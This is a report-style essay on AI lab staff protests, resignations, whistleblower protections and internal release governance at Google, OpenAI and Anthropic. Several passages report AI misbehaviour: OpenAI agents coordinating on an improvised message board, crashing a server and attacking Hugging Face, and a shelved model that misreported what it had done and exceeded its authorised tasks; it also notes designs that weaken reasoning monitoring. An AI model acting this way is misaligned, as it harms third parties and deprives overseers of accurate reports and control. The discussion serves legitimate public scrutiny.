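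Outside Google, Turner sought help from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell at a conference in Paris in February. Bengio's office declined to make a statement. Russell called the pressure on Anthropic an "extortion racket" on stage and said that the association he leads would probably poll its members on whether to take a position. Turner says that neither a poll nor a statement followed, and that the association's interim director gave him several reasons, including a lack of time before Anthropic's deadline. This is Turner's own account, and he warns that readers cannot check his descriptions of private conversations.

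The campaign may still have made the Pentagon hesitate to rely on Google. In March the New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant because the company had dropped a contract after the 2018 protests, and that the brief supporting Anthropic had added to their concerns. A protest can therefore make a company a less attractive supplier for years, even if it does not improve the terms of the company's later contracts.

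### What Google agreed to

Under the deal, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", though the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Turner considers the restriction non-binding. Even a binding one would be hard to enforce on a classified network, where Google can see little of what its models do.

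Google says it still holds that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also says that giving the military access to its commercial models is a responsible way to support national security. In October a spokesperson told the BBC that Google reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. These statements do not explain how Google would find out if the Pentagon violated these limits.

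### The case for military work

Some prominent researchers think Google was wrong to ban work on AI weapons in 2018 and right to drop the ban later. Andrew Ng said he was very glad about the reversal, TechCrunch reported in *Andrew Ng is ‘very glad’ Google dropped its AI weapons pledge* (2025). He asked how an American company could refuse to help soldiers who risk their lives for the country. Hassabis argues that the world has become more dangerous and that nobody can take the victory of democratic values for granted.

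A democratic army without good AI might lose to an authoritarian one that has it, and better image analysis could spare civilians if it reduced mistakes. Employee campaigns also raise a question of legitimacy, because voters can remove a government but not the staff of a technology company. Anthropic accepts much of this case for military work, since it sought classified work and objected to only two uses.

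These are good reasons to work with the military, but they do not show that a company should accept every lawful use. Turner argues that even if democracies need autonomous weapons to survive, Google could still supply models for some uses and refuse others. He admits that this reply has a practical weakness, because the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and Google would have had to walk away. Other companies would have supplied the models, and refusing would have helped mainly by setting an example.

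### What had changed since 2018

Belfield's first condition, a shared culture, had weakened. About 600 people signed the April letter, roughly 0.3% of Google's nearly 195,000 employees, compared with nearly 5% for the Maven letter. These figures overstate how much it weakened, because the organisers had little time and the dispute mattered most to AI staff. At DeepMind, 200 people, about 5% of the staff, had signed a letter against military contracts in 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*.

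Fear may have kept others from signing. Google cut 12,000 jobs in 2023 and fired dozens of employees in 2024 after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from DeepMind over military work in October 2026, told the BBC that people there feared retaliation. Google says its policies forbid retaliation.

Top researchers were still scarce in 2026, but this helped the campaign less than Belfield's analysis might suggest. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind was already losing people to rivals that offered more cash or shares about to go public. When many people leave for money, managers may not notice the few who leave on principle. Researchers who wanted to avoid military work also had few places to go, because most other large AI companies were making similar deals.

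Refusing had also become much more expensive for the company. Suppose 20 engineers will leave over a $9 million contract, and each departure costs the company $1 million. The company loses less by dropping the contract. If refusing also brings government retaliation that costs $200 million, 20 departures are no longer enough to make dropping it worthwhile. It would take more than 200 such engineers, or a handful of people whom the company values at $50 million each. By this reasoning, Turner's attempt to recruit Dean made sense.

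Google had particular reasons to worry about retaliation, since it faced antitrust cases and held many government contracts. When Google dropped Maven in 2018, the Pentagon did not try to cut it off from other customers. Geoffrey Hinton speculated in 2025 that Google had abandoned its weapons ban because it feared ill treatment by the Trump administration. Anthropic's punishment a year later made that fear more reasonable, and the September ruling makes it even more so unless the full court overturns it.

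The Pentagon had also made itself less dependent on any one company. On 1 May it announced agreements for classified networks with eight suppliers, including Google, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The change may be smaller than it looks, because the Pentagon also found replacements for Google in 2018. But a campaign to limit what the military can do, rather than just what one employer sells, now has to succeed at several companies at once.

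The product had also changed. Maven was a separate project with a known purpose, so employees could name it and engineers could refuse to work on it. Gemini is a general-purpose model, and someone who improves its reasoning for ordinary customers improves it for the Pentagon too. Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan argue in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021) that workers claim a say over a system because they are subject to it, make it, or know it closely. Google's engineers still make the model, but they no longer know how it is used on a classified network. Google has since built cloud systems that run without an internet connection, which requires the kind of isolation that nine of its engineers had refused to build.

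Narrower projects still meet resistance. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. It officially cited a lack of resources, but according to records seen by Bloomberg, the decision followed an internal ethics review.

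## Resignations, warnings and the right to speak

A public resignation can combine personal sacrifice with inside knowledge, and it leaves people free to explain what worried them, as Hinton did after leaving Google in 2023. Alex Turner could hardly have published his account of Google's military deal while he still worked there.

A researcher who makes a sacrifice to resign doesn't always have new information to share. One may give up a fortune to announce a fear that anyone could have read about online, while another may disclose something important when leaving for a better job. The public learns little from either resignation unless the researcher explains it, because people also leave labs to found companies, earn more or rest.

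### Two departures from one team

In May 2024 OpenAI lost both leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist, announced his departure first. Fortune (2024) reported that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can.

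Jan Leike followed a couple of days later with nearly the opposite message. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about priorities for some time, and his team had struggled to get computing power even though OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its total. If Leike had said nothing when he left, outsiders would have had only Sutskever's reassurance about a team that both men had led.

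Leike's complaint about computing power was also specific enough for others to check. Fortune (2024) found that OpenAI had never given the team the resources it promised. William Saunders, who had resigned from the team in February, told the US Senate much the same that September. These accounts may not be independent, since Fortune's reporters probably spoke to people from the same small group.

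Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. OpenAI had fired two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked.

### The exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly once it came close to AGI. The year before, he had urged Sam Altman to "pivot to safety" and spend more on safeguards, according to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. Altman said he agreed, but Kokotajlo saw very little change.

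OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused risked losing vested shares, meaning shares they had already earned. Companies often offer departing employees extra money for such a promise, but OpenAI threatened to take back part of their past pay.

Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He later said that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal is among the strongest evidence of sincerity in the history of AI warnings, but it can't show that he was right to put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 70%, as he did that June.

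The agreements also made other departures harder to interpret, because outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content with OpenAI or afraid of losing their shares.

The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May. Altman said the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' shares, one of which Altman had signed. Within days OpenAI promised not to use these powers and released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. Kokotajlo had refused the terms without knowing whether he would keep his shares, but he apparently lost nothing.

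OpenAI quickly gave in and dropped the terms, probably because they were hard to defend in public and dropping them did not require it to delay a model or give the safety team more computing power.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signers worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo said that all four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously because they feared retaliation (OODA Loop, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, 2024). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign by name. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter.

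The signers argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, because the companies knew much more about their systems than they had to tell governments. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

- A company would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested shares and other earned benefits.
- Current and former employees could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
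- The company would support a culture of open criticism, including criticism in public, as long as employees protected trade secrets.
- The company would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for employers. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguished trade secrets, which a competitor could use to copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. For example, a new training method is a trade secret, but the minutes of a meeting where managers overruled their testers are only confidential. The signers mainly wanted to be free to disclose confidential information that was not a trade secret.

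The signers proposed that employees keep the freedom to go public until an adequate anonymous channel exists, and use that channel first once it does. This is a good answer to the fair objection that one mistaken employee might publish sensitive material, because a company could protect most of its secrets by building a channel that employees trust. None of the large labs seems to have publicly accepted all four principles.

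The letter described no particular incident, so readers could not judge how serious the signers' concerns were. The signers could reply that their contracts kept them from describing one. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* placed the letter in a pattern familiar from Meta and Google, in which idealistic employees meet obstacles and speak out, and the company then dissolves their team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

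In his Senate testimony, Saunders (2024) said that nobody knew how to keep AGI safe and under control, and that the Superalignment team had had to "figure it out as we went along". He doubted that OpenAI would be ready in time and thought that the same incentives to hurry affected the whole industry.

### Why whistleblower law misses legal dangers

American employers can usually dismiss an employee for any reason the law does not forbid. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect employees who report crimes or breaches of regulations, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers are not yet regulated.

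Suppose a lab's testers estimate that a new model has a 2% chance of helping an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the managers release it anyway. If no law limits that risk, the managers have not broken the law. A tester who tells a newspaper has broken a confidentiality agreement and may have no legal protection. The same tester would be much better protected when reporting a colleague who had defrauded the government.

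California has closed part of this gap. SB 53, its law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026 and protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious AI incidents. To be protected when they report a danger, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If employees show that reporting such a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

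SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company who can act on them. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside safety organisations. It may also not protect an engineer who trains models and notices a danger, because managing risk is not part of the engineer's job.

Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would cover former employees and contractors as well as current staff. It would also treat a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety as a reportable violation, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Under the bill, the tester in the example would have a much better claim.

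In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, somebody will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats will then control both chambers and seem eager to investigate technology companies. Since the bill has supporters in both parties, its prospects are probably no worse than before.

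Another federal proposal could weaken the Californian protection. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated. The draft would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. An employee in California could then no longer report a breach of those duties, though the protection for warnings about catastrophic danger might survive.

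Companies have changed their own rules too. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic promised in its safety framework not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. But companies can rewrite these policies, as Google did with its AI principles, and employees can do little to enforce them.

### The resignations of 2026

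Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not accuse Anthropic of anything specific, so readers could not learn from the letter what the company should change. The same month, a researcher left OpenAI with a much narrower complaint. She feared that its plan to show advertisements in ChatGPT could lead to "manipulating users", KFGO reported in *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

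Jacob Coxon's resignation in September attracted far more attention than any before it. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote on X that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but that they were locked in a race because they believed no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

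Nolan dates his posts to Monday, 7 September, but the Associated Press, in a report ABC7 carried as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), dates them to Tuesday. The time stamps on his colleagues' replies fit Tuesday better. The AP also reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The number of people was probably lower, because X counts views and one person can view a post several times.

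Coxon revealed few facts that outsiders did not know. Two colleagues still at Anthropic added more. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, confirmed that staff earnestly believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of that above 10% within a decade, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that senior employees were more worried than junior ones.

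Hubinger's 10% is a personal guess, and working at Anthropic gives him only a limited advantage in making it. But he is well placed to know whether the company has a plan for aligning superintelligence. Nobody has surveyed lab employees well enough to check Marks's remark about seniority, though wider surveys of AI researchers found no such difference.

On 14 September Bilal Chughtai announced that he had left Google DeepMind, where he had worked on safety. He warned that AI could "kill us all" and that capabilities were improving much faster than the methods for controlling them, Asianet Newsable reported. He wanted companies to coordinate and end what he called a "manic race". His warning closely resembled Coxon's, which makes it more likely that such fears are common among lab researchers but isn't further evidence that the fears are justified.

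David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later and explained why in *The Atlantic*. Matias (2026), who knows him, called him principled and pragmatic, and wrote that people should take notice when Robinson decides a problem is too deep to solve from inside. A reputation for patience can make a resignation more convincing, as can a financial sacrifice.

Vie McCoy, another OpenAI researcher, resigned around 4 December over a different fear, that people might survive and even prosper under kindly machines but permanently lose the power to govern themselves. *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) quotes McCoy's summary as "p(zoo) rather than p(doom)". AI researchers use "p(doom)" for the probability of a catastrophe such as extinction. McCoy planned to work full-time on a project called Coevolution after leaving.

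Many lab employees share such fears without resigning. David Duvenaud told Canadian MPs that staff discussed their views quite openly on Twitter and that this was not a "secret insider opinion", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. If he is right, resignations now matter more for getting other people to listen than for revealing what lab employees think.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

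Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that he was very happy to be allowed to say he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does". OpenAI later fired him and his colleagues Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026.

Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, while it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He says a manager told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies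 doing.

Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She had once needed access to that inbox for her work, and says she could not get the IT department to remove her access. The three researchers say she told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive message, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

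OpenAI says that all three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The researchers say that board members and senior executives knew about their outside contacts. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sacked OpenAI Insiders Say the Company Is Firing Anyone Who Warns* that they also deny being the source for a news report about OpenAI's new model designs, which make it harder for people to monitor a model's reasoning.

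Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence, possibly for legal reasons. A similar dispute arose in January, when OpenAI fired a safety executive who had objected to a planned product and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denied. Almost nobody in such a position can prove retaliation, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, though they have a stake in the subject because one of the three, Karl Koch, founded an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.

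SB 53 might help someone in Korbak's position only a little. He had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believes OpenAI fired him for that. A court could treat his internal warnings as protected if he had good reason to believe there was a specific and substantial danger. His conversations with METR would probably not be protected, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI.

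The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let its staff continue talking to outside experts. An OpenAI research leader replied in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed. In his blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. He suggested watching whether the company wrote clear and generous rules for working with outsiders, which the three had also requested.

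Even if the dismissals were justified, the vague explanation may silence people. If employees know only that a colleague spoke "too much" to safety organisations, they can't tell which rule to avoid breaking and will probably stop speaking to those organisations.

### Interviews from inside the labs

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, has offered lab employees a way to speak without resigning. It filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for the website frominside.ai, and had published 12 when SMARTmania described the series. Geoffrey Irving, who worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Nanda put it at 10% or more and called even that absurdly high.

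Palisade admits that the interviewees are not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade also says that it basically agrees with Coxon. The only interviewee from Anthropic is Jeffrey Ladish, who no longer works there and founded Palisade. The series therefore helps explain how some insiders reason, but it shows little about how many agree with them.

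Nanda and Ladish drew opposite conclusions about where to work. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

### Staying or leaving

The usual argument for staying is that someone less concerned would take the job. Suppose a safety researcher persuades her managers to delay four risky releases a year, and her replacement would persuade them to delay two. If she would otherwise have stayed for three years, her leaving would mean six fewer delays. Suppose also that a public resignation has a 10% chance of forcing the company to accept outside reviewers, who would bring about 20 delays. Resigning would then add only two delays on average, so she should stay unless the chance is above 30%.

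If her managers ignore her, however, she achieves no more by staying than her replacement would, so even a small chance of success is enough reason to resign. Leike seems to have been in roughly this position, since he could not get the computing power his team needed. He also lost less influence than most people who resign, because he joined Anthropic within two weeks and continued similar research there.

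Nobody can judge their own influence at a lab impartially, because anyone who wants to keep a good salary has a motive to overestimate it, and anyone who has just resigned has a motive to believe it was small. Well-known safety researchers who stay also make a lab look more responsible to customers and new recruits, whether or not its managers listen to them.

The job a researcher leaves also matters. Coxon worked on training models, so by leaving he stopped contributing to the race he was criticising, although Anthropic could probably replace him. Chughtai worked on safety, and his departure left Google DeepMind with one fewer person on the problem that worried him most. The complicity argument is therefore much stronger for people who make AI more capable. Safety researchers can sometimes continue their work elsewhere. Joshua Achiam expected to do so when he left OpenAI in July 2026 after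 almost nine years. According to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026), he thought it possible to work on AI safety from outside a frontier lab. But outsiders usually can't examine the newest systems before release.

Resignations can also make a company less cautious, because the most worried people leave first. Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on researchers who tried to publish work about the risks of AGI. Each departure leaves fewer colleagues to resist such pressure.

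A threat to leave avoids this loss if the employer gives in, and it is much stronger when many people make it together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, about 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Many threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within days. Transformer noted that Leike and Kokotajlo appeared not to have signed. No group of employees has yet made a comparable threat over safety. The OpenAI staff also had a financial reason to act, because their shares might have become almost worthless if the company collapsed.

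Irving thinks AI labs exaggerate how much their race is purely a coordination problem, and that a company could simply stop on its own. If he is right, employees who want to slow AI development can reasonably start by pressuring their own employer, even if its competitors carry on. Wiblin argues for doing this loudly from inside and sometimes resigning in public, because companies fear that staff will conclude they work for the bad guys and that recruitment will suffer.

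Nanda has spoken out while keeping his job for more than two years. He signed the Right to Warn letter under his own name in 2024, and he still works at Google DeepMind while openly discussing the chance of extinction. His example shows that an employee can sometimes do both, but only his employer knows how much criticism it would tolerate.

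## Safety posts inside AI companies

Neel Nanda stays at Google DeepMind because he believes his work there reduces the risks from AI. Many researchers with similar fears have made the same choice, and a few have formal authority over what their company releases. How much they can achieve depends largely on who can block a model's release and who can overrule that person.

### The case for working inside

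A safety researcher at a frontier lab can study the newest models before outsiders see them. This matters for alignment because a method that controls last year's model may fail on a more capable one. She can also examine how a model works internally, while a customer can only send it requests and read the answers. And she can object to a launch while managers can still change the plan.

Another argument is that if somebody is going to build very powerful AI anyway, it may be better for careful companies to lead. A leading company can show that safeguards are affordable, and governments and competitors have reason to listen to it.

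Anthropic is the largest application of this argument. Its seven co-founders quit OpenAI in 2020 and started the company the next year, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that they were worried about OpenAI's focus on products and thought its safety measures were insufficient. They founded a competitor to OpenAI rather than a research institute, which would have had no frontier model to study unless a lab gave it access to one.

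The founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity. This makes it less likely that money is their reason for being in the race, although the remaining 20% could still be a fortune in a company that expected a stock-market value of $1.5 trillion in autumn 2026. The pledge does not reduce their control over the company.

### Who can stop a model at OpenAI

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges how dangerous a model is and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Managers then decide whether to release it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can stop them. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The Decoder reported that in 2024 OpenAI gave the committee and the full board the power to delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed.

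The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general set several conditions for not objecting. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can demand safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he can attend all the company's board meetings. Fortune (2025) noted that the parallel agreement with California names only him and the state's attorney general.

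Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up models on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, called this encouraging but pointed out that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. The committee may have prevented a dangerous release, or only asked for another week of tests.

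Nobody outside the nonprofit's board seems to have a formal right to overrule the committee. But its members are directors of the nonprofit, and the other directors could presumably replace them. Nearly all of those other directors also sit on the company's board. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any staff of their own. They therefore depend on the company to tell them what is going wrong.

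A power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the model. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May 2026. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The attack followed that weekend. The committee oversees development as well as releases, but outsiders don't know whether anybody told it about the earlier warnings.

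### Who can stop a model at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Under the policy, internal experts write a Risk Report every three to six months. The officer and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, then normally decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about developing or deploying the models. The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. The officer also reviews major contracts and investigates possible breaches, which employees can report anonymously.

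A Risk Report needs approval from Anthropic's board and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if the case for going ahead rests largely on a comparison with competitors. Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help a skilled team make a biological weapon. If Anthropic argues that its safeguards prevent this, Amodei and the officer can approve the report themselves. If it argues that the model adds little danger because competitors already sell something similar, the board and the Trust must also agree. The extra check is sensible here because every lab in a race can make that argument.

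The Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and it elects a majority of the board. It can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report. It cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it can remove directors it elected and choose others who might dismiss him. That would probably take too long to stop a particular release.

The Trust may also be less independent of the founders than it appears. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a republished news report, describes a seven-member board. The Trust chooses three directors and the other shareholders choose three. The Trust also nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but it needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits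 on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes for the directors the Trust does not choose.

Under the terms described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a large enough majority of shareholders could also get around the trustees by rewriting the Trust's rules without its consent. Anthropic may have changed this for its stock-market listing.

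Giving the founders so much power protects Anthropic's mission from impatient investors. It protects the mission much less if the founders make a mistake about safety or come to care more about winning than they did in 2021.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The promise was generous because safety experiments on large models need the same chips the company uses to train and run its products.

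OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. Fortune found that year that the team never got the computing power it was promised, as Leike's complaint had suggested. OpenAI said it was moving the team's members into its other research groups to help the whole company reach its safety goals. Altman conceded that OpenAI had a lot more to do on safety.

The explanation has some merit as an argument about organisation, since safety researchers may influence product teams more by working alongside them. But it does not account for the missing computing power, and a separate team with its own budget makes it easier to see how much a company spends on safety.

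The promise was easy to evade even before the team disappeared. OpenAI had published no yearly schedule, so it could have provided almost nothing for three years and still claimed to be on course. The promised 20% was also a share of OpenAI's computing power in July 2023. If the total had since grown fivefold, the promise would have amounted to only 4% of the new total. Outsiders could not check how many chips the team received. The team's leaders had to request chips from the same managers who had made the promise, and could do little except leave when those managers refused.

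### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023, setting out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level needed. The framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also treat it as a commitment to pause.

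The pledge had some effect while it lasted. To meet the framework's third level, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. It activated this level of protection in May 2025. The company says the framework led it to develop stronger safeguards.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

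- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But these tests did not prove that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results.
- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- The highest levels might require safeguards that no company could build alone. A RAND report had called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

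Anthropic said in the new framework that if it paused alone, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace and it could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

The argument about pausing alone is sound within limits, as the payoff table for two labs illustrates. But Anthropic's founders already knew about the race when they made the promise in 2023. A pledge to pause is useful mainly if it holds when pausing would hurt the company making it, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge before facing that situation. The company wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

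Anthropic replaced the pledge with two narrower promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained those risks, it will match their standards, even if that requires a delay. The second promise resembles the conditional promise that works in the payoff table. But Anthropic judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know. In a close race with at least one careless competitor, neither promise requires it to delay. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still choose to pause.

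Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Anthropic can reply that it had always called the framework a living document and that it published the change with its reasons. Both points are fair, but they also show how weak the pledge was as a costly signal. Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion eight months later suggests that investors did not mind the change.

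### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, according to Rai (2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. For example, an agent like this might be asked to tidy one folder but also delete files elsewhere without mentioning it.

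Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, though Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* could not report which ones. Large developers have rarely given up a release on safety grounds. OpenAI also announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to say that a new product was not good enough.

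However, OpenAI did not have to give up much. GPT-6 Astra was already available, OpenAI had added two more models to the series the week before, and others were on the way, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since customers dislike agents that exceed their instructions and misreport their work. After a summer of incidents, another failure would have been particularly embarrassing. The case shows that test results can stop a release when safety and business interests roughly align, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if they conflicted.

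OpenAI has not made clear whether Jain's team, Altman or Kolter's committee made the decision. A company that shelves a release can also still use the model internally. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were inside the company, so a lower bar for internal models could be a serious weakness.

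### Lending respectability

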